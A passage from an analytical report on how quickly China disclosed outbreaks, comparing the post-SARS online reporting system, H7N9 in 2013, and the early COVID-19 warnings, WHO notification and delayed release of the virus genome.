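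Whether the 1996 rule was still in force probably mattered less after 2004 than it had during SARS, because an official who cited it as a reason not to report to Beijing would have been breaking a newer law that carried penalties. But the old rule and the new law had nearly the same effect on what the public could know, because both let the ministry, or a body it had authorised, decide when to make an announcement.

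### The online reporting system

The most expensive change was a national online reporting system. From January 2004, hospitals entered cases of notifiable diseases into it, and the Center for Disease Control in Beijing could see them. Huang (2020), in *China's Public Health Response to the COVID-19 Outbreak*, describes it as a way for grassroots health workers to report a potential outbreak directly to the national centre. Yang (2026), a political scientist at the University of Chicago, writes in *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?* that automated alerts were added later and that the system measured reporting time in hours, whereas reporting had once taken days.

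The system was meant to keep local officials from holding back reports by letting doctors enter cases directly into a national database, without relying on the city or province to pass them on. This technical solution to a political problem worked well when doctors knew what to enter.

A new disease is harder to enter in the reporting system because it has no name and no test. In 2004, China created a separate category for pneumonia of unknown cause to catch another SARS. A doctor who suspected such a case had to take it to a hospital panel before entering it, and colleagues or managers could object at that step. *Use of National Pneumonia Surveillance to Describe Influenza A(H7N9) Virus Epidemiology* (Xiang, Havers and colleagues, 2013) examined all the cases reported in this category from 2004 to early May 2013 and found that hospitals underused it and reported inconsistently.

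Yang identifies the chain of command as a second weakness. In practice, local disease control centres answered to their own health commissions and governments, and only loosely to the national centre. Local officials could no longer block a report by failing to pass it on, but they still employed the people who filed it.

### H7N9 in 2013

The new arrangements had their first serious test in 2013, ten years after SARS. On 19 February an 87-year-old man in Shanghai fell ill with what turned out to be H7N9, a bird flu virus that nobody had previously found in humans. He died on 4 March, and a second Shanghai patient, aged 27, died on 10 March. The national Center for Disease Control confirmed the virus on 29 March. Two days later the government notified the WHO, announced three cases to the public, and released the genetic sequences through GISAID, an international database of flu viruses.

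| Start | H7N9: notice to the WHO, public release and sequences (31 March 2013) | SARS: notice to the WHO | SARS: public figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| First event: first known illness | 40 days | 83 or 87 days | 87 days |
| Centre's knowledge | 2 days | 18 or 22 days | 22 days |

The two-day delay for H7N9 is counted from the laboratory result. National officials may have heard of unusual deaths in Shanghai earlier, in which case the delay was longer. Even so, disclosure was much faster than during SARS, and it came without pressure from a foreign magazine or a surgeon's letter. Scientists abroad could begin work on tests and vaccines at once. A joint team of Chinese and foreign experts investigated the outbreak in April, whereas in 2003 the WHO's team waited more than a week for permission to enter Guangdong.

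Better laboratories account for part of the gain, because an early warning is easier to give once the cause of an outbreak is known. According to Huang, China took more than four months from the first illness to identify the cause of SARS, but 38 days for H7N9.

H7N9 was also an easy case for disclosure. Influenza of a new subtype is one of the four diseases that a government must report automatically, so once the laboratory had its result, officials in Beijing did not have to answer the four questions or judge how serious the outbreak was. The virus also rarely passed from person to person, so the government could respond by closing live poultry markets. This hurt poultry farmers, but the government did not have to shut a city or admit that hospitals were infecting their patients.

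The episode also cannot show whether officials would have announced the virus during the National People's Congress, because laboratories did not identify it until the congress was over. The congress met from 5 to 17 March 2013 and installed a new president and premier, as it had in March 2003. Both early deaths came before it closed, and the announcement came two weeks after. The date of the laboratory finding is enough to explain this timing, and there is no good evidence that anyone held the finding back.

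Control of unofficial information changed much less. Police in several provinces detained at least ten people that April for spreading rumours about the virus. The government had become quicker to publish its own findings but still punished people who published before it did. This does little harm to other countries when laboratories recognise a disease in time, but it is more dangerous when doctors are the first to understand the threat and no official body has yet confirmed their findings.

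### Faster reporting worldwide

Some of China's improvement would probably have happened anyway, because outbreak reporting was getting faster almost everywhere. Chan, Brewer and colleagues (2010), in *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection*, studied outbreaks in notices the WHO published between 1996 and 2009. The estimated median time from the start of an outbreak to its discovery fell from 29.5 days in 1996 to 13.5 days in 2009, and the median time from start to public communication fell from 40 days to 19.

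In the study's statistical model, discovery improved by 7.3% a year and public communication by 6.2% a year. Roughly, an undiscovered outbreak was 7.3% more likely to be discovered on any given day than a comparable outbreak a year earlier. The Western Pacific, the WHO region that includes China, was the only region with a statistically significant gain in discovery, of about 10% a year, but it had no significant gain in public communication. This is consistent with the Chinese reforms, which improved detection far more than publication. However, the region also includes Japan, Australia and Vietnam, and the study did not analyze China separately.

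The trend is hard to credit to the new regulations because it began well before 2007 and the internet spread over the same years. The medians also leave out outbreaks that governments successfully hid.

China's public disclosure of H7N9 looks less impressive against these medians, because it came forty days after the first patient fell ill, twice the worldwide median for 2009. But an unknown virus that infects a few scattered people is harder to recognise than cholera, and most of the forty days passed before anyone knew what the patients had.

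### Confidence in 2019

By the end of the decade, Chinese officials had reason to think the problem was largely solved. In January 2018, Xi Jinping warned them to stay vigilant against diseases such as SARS. The legislature then inspected how eight provinces and regions were applying the infectious diseases law. According to Yang, its report openly described weak local disease control centres, unstable funding and poor coordination between departments.

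In July 2019 the National Health Commission, which had taken over the health ministry's work, held a national exercise in which officials practised reporting, testing and public communication for an imported coronavirus. Hubei province ran its own drills for the Military World Games in Wuhan that October, in case a visitor brought in MERS, a coronavirus disease first found in the Middle East. In both scenarios the disease came from abroad, so officials did not have to practise telling the world about one that had started in China.

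That spring George Gao, the head of the national Center for Disease Control, said he was "very confident" that "SARS-like events" would not recur, citing the surveillance system. In December, he learned from social media about the pneumonia outbreak in Wuhan.

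## COVID-19: the first warnings and the notice to WHO

### Hospital alarms and leaked notices

Xu (2020), in *Timeline*, dates the first known case of COVID-19 to 8 December 2019, in Wuhan, the capital of Hubei province. A clinical study that Huang cites puts the first patient's symptoms a week earlier. On 24 December, doctors with a pneumonia patient who was not responding to the usual treatment sent a sample to a private laboratory. On 26 December, a respiratory doctor, Zhang Jixian, saw the first of three sick members of one family. She told her hospital the next day, and the hospital told the district's disease control centre. 27 December is therefore the earliest firm date on which a government body knew of the outbreak.

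Zhang had seen seven such patients by 29 December and raised the alarm again. On 30 December the Wuhan Municipal Health Commission sent hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown cause linked to the Huanan Seafood Market. It also forbade anyone to release information about treatment without approval. Internet users in Wuhan leaked the notices within minutes.

A patient's laboratory report, positive for SARS, also leaked that evening. Ai Fen, head of emergency medicine at Wuhan Central Hospital, sent a picture of it, with the result circled in red, to colleagues and a former classmate. A few hours later Li Wenliang, an ophthalmologist at the same hospital, passed it on to his own classmates. The picture and the notices both circulated widely overnight.

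Social media posts of these leaked notices alerted George Gao at the national Center for Disease Control. According to Swaine's *Chinese Crisis Decision Making* (2020), Gao then asked his counterpart in Wuhan why the city had not used the direct reporting system "for so many days". According to Xu, Wuhan reported to the National Health Commission and to Gao's centre on the same day, 30 December, so the formal report may have arrived after he had seen the leak. The news took at least three days from Zhang's first alarm to reach Beijing, and it did not come through the online system.

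On the morning of 31 December a Chinese business site reported on the notices. That afternoon the Wuhan commission published its first statement. It reported 27 cases, called the disease "preventable and controllable" and said investigators had found no apparent human-to-human transmission. The order of events suggests that the leak pushed the commission to publish. But officials also met in Wuhan that day and decided to close the market, so they might have told the public something even without the leak.

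### Who told the WHO

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021), a review requested by WHO member states, identifies three ways the news reached the WHO on 31 December, none of which was a message from the Chinese government. Health officials in Taiwan saw the press coverage and emailed the WHO to ask for more information. ProMED, a US-based website that collects outbreak reports, posted a machine translation of a Chinese news story, and the WHO's monitoring system picked it up in Geneva. The WHO's office in China also noticed the Wuhan commission's statement shortly after it appeared and passed it to the regional office.

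WHO was slow to make clear how it had learned of the outbreak. On 4 January it tweeted that China "has reported to WHO" a cluster of cases, and its first formal statement the next day used the phrase "was informed" without saying by whom. The first timeline from WHO (2020), published in April, described the Wuhan commission as "reporting" the cluster but did not specify the recipient. By 18 May WHO's Western Pacific office was writing that the organisation had detected the reports on the commission's website. On 29 June a new timeline from WHO (2020) replaced the April version and stated that the China office "picked up a media statement". Medical Xpress (2020) reported the revision as an admission that WHO's own office, not China, had raised the alarm.

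So the WHO found the statement on its own. The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*, a chronology written for the US Congress, states that China "may not have proactively notified" the WHO as the International Health Regulations require. The WHO asked China for information on 1 January and again on 2 January. The National Health Commission responded on 3 January by briefing the WHO's China office and giving it initial information on 44 cases. Gao told the head of the American disease control agency about the outbreak the same day.

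Whether that answer was late depends on which request started the 24-hour time limit. The Independent Panel treats the message of 1 January as a request for information and dates the formal request for verification to 3 January, which would mean China replied within the day. But Michael Ryan, the WHO's emergencies chief, told reporters that his colleagues had formally requested verification on 1 January, which would mean China took two days. It is harder to say whether China should have notified the WHO before anyone asked.

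### The Annex 2 test on 31 December

Based on what officials knew by the evening of 31 December, the Wuhan outbreak met the Annex 2 test, which requires a yes answer to two of its four questions.

| Question | Evidence on 31 December | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Serious impact? | 27 pneumonia cases in a crowded district; at least one patient not responding to the usual treatment; no known deaths or infected staff | Probably yes |
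| Unusual or unexpected? | Unknown cause; laboratory results pointing to a virus like SARS | Yes |
| Significant risk of international spread? | A hub with direct flights abroad; patients in one family who had not been to the market | Probably yes |
| Significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | By 1 January Taiwan and Hong Kong had announced plans to screen travellers | Arguable |

Only the second answer is beyond dispute, but one more yes is enough. An official who sincerely believed that the patients had caught the disease from animals at one market could have answered no to the third question, and could have cited the absence of deaths to answer no to the first. But he would also have had to argue that a possible relative of SARS in a city of 11 million threatened neither serious harm nor travel restrictions, a weak position for any health ministry that remembered the 2003 outbreak.

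The laboratory report that Ai Fen shared may also have required China to notify WHO, since a government must report even one case of SARS. The SARS result was misleading because the virus turned out to be a different one, but nobody in Wuhan could be sure of that on 30 December.

The regulations allow three days for assessment and notice. If that period started when the National Health Commission heard from Wuhan on 30 December, the notice was due by 2 January. China gave the WHO its information one day later, and only because the WHO had asked. The delay in telling the world that an outbreak existed was therefore small.

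### Case definitions and frightened doctors

China took much longer to say that the disease passed between people, though evidence suggested this from the start. Zhang's first three patients were a couple and their son, and the Independent Panel records that only the wife had been to the market. Yang says in *Dali Yang*, an interview with Peaple (2024), that none of the three had been there. Either way, at least two of them caught the disease somewhere else, most likely at home. The panel concludes that the evidence was not definitive in December, but that by the end of the month there were signs that transmission between people was likely.

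Officials then adopted a case definition that required a link to the market, so it could not pick up such evidence. Yang explains that some leading experts feared a looser rule would produce too many suspected cases to test during flu season. Swaine adds that officials were to pass on the criteria only by telephone, in person or in voice messages, which left little written record.

The city closed the market on 1 January, so if animals there were the only source, new cases should soon have stopped. Patients with the same symptoms kept arriving, but the case definition excluded anyone without a link to the market. The official figures therefore showed an outbreak that was ending, which appeared to support the theory that the market was the only source. One large hospital ran its own tests early in January, concluded that the virus was contagious and tried to report this.

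Doctors who might have contradicted the figures in public had a reason to keep quiet. Police disciplined eight people for spreading false information, and national television broadcast the news on 2 January. According to Huang, all eight were health workers. On 3 January police had Li Wenliang sign a statement that he had made false claims and disturbed public order. Ai Fen also received a reprimand. Yang told the Associated Press, in an investigation carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, that it was "intimidation of an entire profession". Li fell ill with the virus and died on 7 February, aged 33. The authorities later exonerated him.

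The official case count rose from 27 on 31 December to 44 on 3 January and 59 on 5 January. The Wuhan commission then stopped publishing updates while the city held its annual political meetings, from 6 to 10 January. When it resumed on 11 January, it announced 41 cases, fewer than before because laboratory tests had confirmed only some of the suspected patients. It reported no new cases since 3 January and no infected health workers.

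Both points were wrong. One doctor at a Wuhan hospital had caught the disease by 6 January and another by 11 January, and the hospital held an internal meeting about keeping the infections out of the press. Chinese disease control experts later reported in an article that seven health workers were infected between 1 and 11 January. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that 1,723 people in the city had symptoms by 12 January, about 42 times the official figure. That day, the provincial health commission tightened the rules again, so that a hospital could report a case only after city and provincial experts had confirmed it and the province had approved.

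It is uncertain how much of this reached Beijing. Huang cites Chinese disease control officials who said that Wuhan entered cases into the online system from 3 to 10 January, after which the system stopped working for two weeks. The Associated Press obtained internal bulletins showing that the national centre registered no cases from 5 to 17 January, but it could not establish whether local officials failed to report cases or national officials failed to record them.

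### From 14 to 20 January

A woman flew from Wuhan to Thailand on 8 January, and airport staff there stopped her because she had a fever. On 13 January Thailand announced that she had the new virus, making her the first confirmed case outside China. She had not visited the Huanan market, but the Chinese case definition could not exclude her because Thai scientists had diagnosed her.

The next day Ma Xiaowei, the head of the National Health Commission, warned provincial health officials in a teleconference of a "significantly increasing likelihood" that the disease would spread. On 15 January, the national Center for Disease Control raised its emergency response to the highest level. Officials distributed test kits, relaxed the criteria for confirming cases and ordered hospitals nationwide to screen patients. Officials told the public none of this, and Wuhan's health commission was still calling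 the risk of sustained human-to-human transmission low. On 18 January, 40,000 families in the city gathered for a new year banquet.

Accounts differ on what the leadership believed that week. The Associated Press, working from internal documents, concludes that top officials had privately determined by 14 January that they were probably facing a pandemic. Huang notes that Ma told the provinces on the teleconference that human-to-human transmission "remains to be closely monitored", and takes this as a sign that the commission did not yet understand the outbreak. Swaine finds no clear proof that officials deliberately covered up an outbreak they knew to be deadly and highly contagious, and he blames strict criteria and slow approvals.

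Huang's reading fits Ma's words better, but it is a weaker excuse than it seems. Officials who were sure enough to put the whole health system on its highest alert were also sure enough to warn the public that the disease might be spreading between people. Xi Jinping had also known about the outbreak for at least a week by then. In a speech published in February, he said he had given instructions on controlling it at a Politburo Standing Committee meeting on 7 January.

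Outsiders and senior doctors then established within three days that the virus spread between people. On the night of 17 January, Yuen Kwok-yung, a professor in Hong Kong, wrote urgently to the national Center for Disease Control about a family whose members had infected one another, including one who had never been to Wuhan. The next day the National Health Commission sent him to Wuhan with a senior group led by Zhong Nanshan, a doctor famous for his work on SARS. Local doctors gave the visitors scripted answers, according to Huang, but Zhong persisted and learned that one patient had infected 14 health workers at a single hospital. An earlier expert team had spent ten days in the city without hearing of any infected staff, and its leader caught the virus there.

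The group briefed the government in Beijing, and on 20 January Zhong announced on national television that the disease spread between people. This was three weeks after the first public statement and six days after the teleconference. The Associated Press estimates that more than 3,000 people caught the virus in those six days. By the time Wuhan went into lockdown on 23 January, five million people had left the city.

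### What WHO officials said in private

The WHO praised China's openness throughout January, but its officials were less satisfied in internal meetings. The Associated Press obtained recordings of those meetings for a report that the Los Angeles Times published as *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak*. Gauden Galea, the WHO's representative in China, complained that "they're giving it to us 15 minutes before it appears on CCTV", the state broadcaster. Ryan wanted to "shift gears" and press China for more information. He thought the WHO needed to analyse the data itself, because other countries would otherwise doubt what China said about transmission and act on their own.

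WHO officials lacked detailed data on patients, such as when each fell ill, whom each had met and how many were hospital staff, which would show whether the disease was spreading between people. Chinese officials held further briefings on 11 and 16 January and gave a fuller list of cases at the second. But the recordings indicate that China took at least two weeks after 11 January to provide the detailed data the WHO wanted. WHO officials also complained that China was technically meeting its obligations, which suggests that the regulations were as much a problem as China's conduct.

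The missing data affected what the WHO told everyone else. On 14 January, the day of the internal teleconference, the WHO tweeted that Chinese investigators had found "no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission", but one of its experts said at a briefing that day that limited transmission was certainly possible. Its emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January and split evenly on whether to recommend declaring an international emergency, partly because several members thought they had too little information. The WHO declared one on 30 January.

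### The Chinese government's account

The State Council Information Office published the government's account in a 2020 white paper, *Fighting COVID-19: China in Action*. As summarised in *The impact of Public Health Emergency (PHE) on the news dissemination strength*, a study of Chinese-language video bloggers, the white paper says that the hospital reported unexplained pneumonia to the district disease control centre on 27 December. It says that on 31 December the Wuhan commission confirmed 27 cases and told the public to wear masks and avoid closed or crowded places. According to an official timeline, China began "regularly informing" the WHO on 3 January. A foreign ministry spokesman called allegations of a cover-up "groundless" and said China had reported the outbreak to the WHO immediately. Xi has said that China always provided information "in a most timely fashion".

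The dates in this account match those of outside investigators, and the advice on masks was sensible. The claim of an immediate report to the WHO is true only if a statement on a city website counts as a report. *Lessons Learnt From the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a review favourable to Beijing, also says that Chinese officials informed the WHO within a week of identifying the first cases. This is correct if the week is counted from Zhang's alarm on 27 December to the briefing on 3 January.

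Beijing assigned blame mainly through dismissals. In February 2020 it removed the Party secretaries of Wuhan and Hubei and the two top officials of the provincial health commission. It dismissed no national officials, whereas in 2003 it had dismissed the health minister. In its interim report of January 2021, the Independent Panel faulted national as well as local authorities, writing that measures "could have been applied more forcefully by local and national health authorities", as quoted in The Week's *Independent panel slams China and WHO over Covid-19 response*.

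The lags, in days, show why both sides can cite the record:

| Start | Public statement (31 December) | Information to the WHO (3 January) | Transmission confirmed in public (20 January) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First event: first known illness, 1 or 8 December | 30 or 23 | 33 or 26 | 50 or 43 |
| First official knowledge: district centre, 27 December | 4 | 7 | 24 |
| Centre's knowledge: National Health Commission, 30 December | 1 | 4 | 21 |

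China gave notice abroad four days after the central government learned of the outbreak, much faster than the 18 or 22 days it took with SARS and close to the two days it took with the H7N9 bird flu in 2013. It took 21 days to confirm that the virus spread between people, which other governments needed to know more than they needed to know about a cluster of pneumonia.

### What earlier action might have changed

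Huang cites a study estimating that China would have had 86% fewer cases if the government had introduced travel restrictions, social distancing, early case detection and isolation two weeks earlier. The Wuhan lockdown began on 23 January, so strict controls would have had to start on about 9 January.

A rough calculation gives a similar answer. The Associated Press, using retrospective Chinese data, found that the outbreak grew by a factor of 100 to 200 between 2 and 30 January. At a constant rate, it would have grown 10 to 14 times every two weeks, so acting two weeks earlier would have prevented 90 to 93% of cases. It would have grown about threefold in the six days after the teleconference, so acting six days earlier would have prevented roughly two thirds of cases. Growth was not constant, however, because the lockdown slowed it in the last week.

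Both figures assume that the government would have acted as forcefully with less evidence, and that people would have complied. On 9 January Wuhan had 41 confirmed cases and had announced no deaths. Hardly any government would have sealed off a city of that size on that evidence. Yang accepts this, but argues that officials could still have locked down particular neighbourhoods, and that merely mentioning a SARS-like virus would have led people who remembered 2003 to take precautions.

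The estimates cover cases in China, and the benefit abroad is harder to judge. Thailand, Vietnam and Singapore, among others, began preparing in January with the information they had. Most governments did little even after the WHO declared an emergency on 30 January. The Independent Panel calls February "a lost month" in its companion volume, *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021).

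## COVID-19: the genome sequence and the control of virus data

A government that hears of an unexplained pneumonia abroad can screen travellers for fever, but it cannot test them for the disease until somebody releases the genome of the virus. A coronavirus genome is a string of about 30,000 chemical letters. Once a laboratory has read the genome from a patient's sample, it can send the sequence anywhere as a text file, without shipping infected material.

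Test makers search the file for short stretches of letters that no other virus shares, then build a test that detects them in a swab. Vaccine designers look for the gene for the spike, the protein the virus uses to attach to human cells, and can start work without handling the virus. Doctors in different countries can compare files to see whether their patients have the same disease.

Thailand needed a sequence for this last purpose. Airport staff had stopped the traveller from Wuhan on 8 January, and by the next day Supaporn Wacharapluesadee's team at Chulalongkorn University had worked out part of the virus's genome. The Associated Press reported in *China significantly delayed releasing coronavirus info* (2020) that she spent 10 January searching for a match and found none, because nobody had published a sequence from Wuhan. At least seven laboratories in China already had all or most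 of the sequence.

### Who had the sequence, and when

| Laboratory | Date | What it had, and where the result went |
|---|---|---|
| Vision Medicals, a company in Guangzhou | 27 December | Most of the genome; told the hospital, Wuhan officials and the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences |
| Institute of Pathogen Biology, part of that academy, in Beijing | 28 December | Nearly the whole genome; sent to GenBank, a US government database, which did not publish it |
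| BGI, a large genomics company | 29 December | A new coronavirus about 80% similar to SARS; positive results reached the Wuhan health commission as early as 1 January |
| Wuhan Institute of Virology | 2 January | Full genome |
| China's Center for Disease Control (China CDC) | 3 January | Full genome |
| Institute of Pathogen Biology, again | 5 January | Full genome; the academy submitted a report |
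| Zhang Yongzhen's group, Shanghai | 5 January | Full genome; told the National Health Commission and sent it to GenBank |
| Wuhan University | 7 January | A sequence matching the Wuhan Institute of Virology's |

The first two entries come from the same patient, a 65-year-old man who worked at the Huanan market. Vision Medicals handled the result cautiously before any known order to do so. *How Early Signs of a SARS-Like Virus Were Spotted, Spread, and Throttled* (2020), an investigation by the Chinese business magazine Caixin, reports that the company telephoned the doctor instead of sending the result as usual. A post apparently written by an employee explained that the staff wanted to study such a significant finding more closely.

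A third company, CapitalBio Medlab, wrongly reported the virus as SARS. Ai Fen circled that result in red, and Li Wenliang passed it on.

The sequence submitted on 28 December became public knowledge only in 2024, when Republicans in the US House of Representatives released documents from the American health department. Ren Lili, a virologist at the Institute of Pathogen Biology, had sent it to GenBank four days after doctors took the swab. GenBank's staff checked the sequence's technical format but not its importance for public health, according to a department letter quoted in the South China Morning Post's *China delayed publication of Covid-19 gene sequence in early days of pandemic*. On 31 December they asked Ren to resubmit it with more technical details. She did not reply, and the system deleted the entry on 16 January, according to Mueller's *Before the coronavirus pandemic, overlooked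 clues from Chinese scientists*.

*E&C Investigation Reveals China's Lack of COVID-19 Transparency*, from the Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, presents the episode as another reason not to trust facts supplied by the Chinese government. The episode does weaken the official chronology in *China's timely sharing of coronavirus information helps the world* (2021), by the state news agency Xinhua, which starts on 2 January, when China CDC received samples from Hubei, and omits the December sequences. But the submission also shows that a scientist at a state institute tried to put the genome into GenBank, an American public database, before any known order against it. If GenBank had published it, the delay would have been a few days.

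Nobody has explained why Ren did not answer. Officials began ordering laboratories to stop work the next day, which could account for it.

### The notice of 3 January

The first order came on 1 January, when an official at the Hubei health commission telephoned a genomics company and told it to stop testing samples from Wuhan, destroy those it had and report any future results to the authorities, according to an employee who spoke to Caixin anonymously.

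On 3 January the National Health Commission issued a written notice to laboratories across the country. It covered blood, throat swabs, sputum and other samples from patients, suspected patients and their close contacts. Laboratories had to hand over samples to government-designated institutions or destroy them on the spot. The notice also forbade any institution or person to release information about the tests or experiments without authorisation, and threatened violators with severe punishment.

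The text is well attested. Caixin and the Associated Press both saw it, and U.S. Right to Know's *Beijing ordered destruction of early coronavirus samples, secret memo shows*, from an American campaign group, published a copy obtained by suing the State Department. (The group used machine translation, so its English wording is approximate.)

None of these accounts mentions a secrecy grade. According to Chinascope, a website that summarises Chinese-language reports, the notice was marked as not for public release. The commission therefore seems to have controlled the genome through an administrative order based on health and biosafety law, without needing the State Secrets Law. The order was quicker than classification and bound companies and universities as well as government offices.

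The commission also assigned China CDC and three other institutions that day to identify the pathogen in parallel, according to a timeline from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Shi Zhengli's laboratory at the Wuhan Institute of Virology had finished its sequence the day before, and the notice barred the lab from publishing it. One virologist told Caixin that even this institute had to destroy its samples, but Xinhua names it among the institutions chosen for the parallel tests, so either the virologist was mistaken or the commission changed its mind.

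### Zhang Yongzhen's release

Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist at the Shanghai Public Health Clinical Center and Fudan University, received samples from Wuhan on 3 January and had sequenced the genome two days later. He warned the National Health Commission that the virus resembled SARS and probably spread through the respiratory tract, and his centre recommended precautions in public places. China CDC raised its internal emergency level the next day but told the public nothing.

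On 8 January the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese scientists had found a new coronavirus. State media confirmed it on 9 January without releasing the genome. Science's *Mystery virus found in Wuhan resembles bat viruses but not SARS* reported that the WHO asked for the sequence that day, and that the decision to release it lay with the top leadership. On 10 January, *Pressure builds on China to share info on new coronavirus* (Schnirring, 2020) noted that scientists were also demanding the sequence on Twitter.

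Edward Holmes, a virologist at the University of Sydney who worked with Zhang, called him on the morning of 11 January to ask whether he could publish the genome. Zhang, who was on a plane about to leave Shanghai, told TIME that he asked for a minute to think and then agreed. His staff emailed the file to Sydney, and Holmes had it posted on virological.org, a discussion site for virus researchers run by a colleague in Scotland. *Novel 2019 coronavirus genome* (Holmes, 2020), the announcement, listed an institute of China CDC among the collaborators, though the release angered China CDC officials.

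Supaporn compared her sequence with Zhang's and found a complete match. Thailand informed the WHO that day. In China, three state laboratories worked overnight to review their own sequences, collect patient data and get the commission's approval. On 12 January they published five sequences through GISAID, the international database, and the commission gave the genome to the WHO.

Health authorities also closed Zhang's laboratory, but accounts differ on when and why. The Associated Press reported in 2020 that they closed it on 12 January, the day after the release. Its later investigation, *How the search for the origins of COVID-19 turned politically poisonous*, dates the closure to as early as 6 January, the day after Zhang's warning, and says the country's top health official ordered it. If the later account is right, the release cannot have caused the closure, though the warning could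 have.

Zhang has given two accounts of his laboratory's closure. He told *Nature*, according to WordDisk's encyclopedia entry *Zhang Yongzhen*, that the closure was not a punishment, that the laboratory had to update its safety procedures because building work had displaced equipment, and that he had not known of the ban on publishing. In an email that Holmes gave to the Associated Press, Zhang wrote that officials "used their official power against me and our colleagues". The email is probably franker, since a scientist working in China had reasons to be careful with a foreign journal. There may also have been a real licensing problem, because the laboratory passed its annual inspection on 5 January but did not obtain the credentials for coronavirus research until 24 January, according to the South China Morning Post.

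### The lag in days

| Start | Zhang's release (11 January) | Authorised release (12 January) |
|---|---|---|
| First event: first known illness, 1 or 8 December | 41 or 34 | 42 or 35 |
| First official knowledge of the outbreak: district centre, 27 December | 15 | 16 |
| First nearly complete sequence in a state institute, 28 December | 14 | 15 |
| Centre's knowledge of the outbreak: National Health Commission, 30 December | 12 | 13 |
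| First full sequence in a state laboratory, 2 January | 9 | 10 |
| China CDC has the full sequence, 3 January | 8 | 9 |
| Zhang tells the National Health Commission, 5 January | 6 | 7 |

The right-hand column measures the government's conduct, and the other shows when foreign laboratories could start work. Nine or ten days is the fairest figure for the central authorities, because they could not release a genome before they had one. With H7N9 in 2013, they took two days from the laboratory result.

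Zhang's release probably shortened the official delay. The three laboratories' overnight rush suggests that they had not planned to publish on 12 January, so the ten days are a poor guide to how long Beijing would have taken without that pressure.

About 600 people caught the virus in the week after the three state laboratories had full sequences, by the Associated Press's count, and infections roughly tripled. An earlier release would not have prevented all of these infections, because most were in Wuhan, where doctors needed a warning more than a genome. The clearest harm from the delay was that Thailand could not confirm its case for two days. Jesse Bloom, a virologist at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center in Seattle, argues that vaccine work could have begun two weeks earlier if the December sequence had been available. Vaccines would then have arrived two weeks earlier only if trials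 and manufacturing had still taken the same amount of time.

### Why the official release took ten days

Chinese officials say they were checking for error, and they had good reason to. CapitalBio's result was wrong, and in 2003 China's chief virologist had blamed SARS on a bacterium. Finding a new virus in a patient also does not prove that the virus caused the illness. Wu Zunyou, China CDC's chief epidemiologist, said the health authorities were not satisfied until every laboratory agreed, according to China Daily's *Fast data sharing boosts global virus fight* (2021). Ren told the newspaper that samples contained very little viral material, which made a complete genome hard to assemble.

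This accounts for the delay up to 8 January, when the commission's experts identified the new coronavirus as the cause, but not for the next four days. Officials were sure enough to name the virus publicly on 9 January, so they were sure enough to release its sequence then. They could also have given the WHO a sequence marked as provisional several days earlier.

The biosafety explanation holds for the samples but not for the ban on publication. The commission had temporarily classed the pathogen as highly dangerous, and a poorly equipped laboratory that grew it might have infected its own staff. SARS had escaped from a Beijing laboratory in 2004. In Xinhua's *China's sharing coronavirus strains with international community active and open* (2020), a commission official described the notice as a guideline against such accidents and said that only laboratories below the required standard had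 to transfer or destroy samples. But a genome sequence is data and cannot infect anyone, and the notice banned publication even by laboratories that met the standard.

Scientists who spoke to the Associated Press blamed rivalry for the delay. They said China CDC promoted staff based on papers in leading journals, and its researchers wanted to publish first. Its experts also said they did not trust Shi's findings and had to verify her data before she could publish. The evidence comes largely from anonymous insiders and scientists abroad, though it fits the rush after Zhang's release. Rivalry would normally speed up publication, because each group fears that another will publish first. It could cause a delay only because the notice stopped everyone else from publishing.

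The approval requirement is therefore the one cause that operated for the whole period. The laboratories needed the commission's permission, and the commission had little to gain from granting it quickly, since the WHO's regulations did not clearly require a government to share a genome. No document shows that officials wanted to hide the sequence from other countries indefinitely. The delay could have happened without that intention, because under the notice a sequence stayed private until somebody decided to release it. Permission came about a day after Zhang published the sequence.

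### Data on the origin of the virus

The controls on publication lasted well beyond January. In early 2020 Xi Jinping ordered new controls on virus research, and a propaganda directive barred the media from reporting on the virus's origin without permission. In a notice that year, China CDC told researchers to send their data to national data centres and follow official rules when publishing papers.

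By then the data had become more dangerous to release. The genome showed only what the virus was, but early samples might show where it came from, and by the spring the American president was blaming China for the pandemic. Later secrecy about origins is therefore weak evidence of why the genome was released late, but better evidence of how China handles technical details once they could affect who is blamed.

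In June 2020 an American archive removed partial virus sequences from early Wuhan cases at the request of the Wuhan University researchers who had submitted them. Bloom recovered the data and argued that the researchers had them deleted to hide their existence. *A critical reexamination of recovered SARS-CoV-2 sequencing data* disputes that the researchers acted in secret or meant to obstruct research into the virus's origin. Scientific American's *Deleted Coronavirus Genome Sequences Trigger Scientific Intrigue* reported that the reason for the request was unclear and that the sequences did not reveal the origin.

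The market data took far longer to appear. When China CDC staff went to sample the Huanan market on 1 January 2020, workers were already disinfecting it and the animals were gone. In March 2023 foreign scientists announced that genetic material collected there in early 2020 contained raccoon dog DNA mixed with the virus. This shows that the animals and the virus had been in the same place, but not that the animals were infected. Chinese researchers had posted the data and then removed them with little explanation. The WHO said China should have shared them years earlier. According to a former China CDC official, the head of the agency's viral disease institute had to retire over the release of the data.

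WHO teams that visited China also struggled to get information. In February 2020, most members of a visiting delegation could not enter Wuhan. The Associated Press found that during a later visit, in January 2021, Chinese officials arranged for market workers to tell the experts that no live wildlife had been on sale. When the WHO's director-general later said it was too early to rule out a laboratory accident, China told the organisation to conduct any further missions in other countries. Other Asian governments also pressed scientists not to look for the virus within their borders.

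Outside researchers have about 20 genomes from patients who fell ill in December 2019, although doctors took samples from at least 100, according to Virginie Courtier-Orgogozo, a French evolutionary biologist quoted by U.S. Right to Know. In June 2025 the WHO's Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens reported that China had still not provided hundreds of early patient sequences, detailed information on the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or records of research and safety conditions at the city's laboratories. In 2024 China's foreign ministry told the Associated Press that the country was open and had shared its data.

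## Three views of what the two epidemics predict

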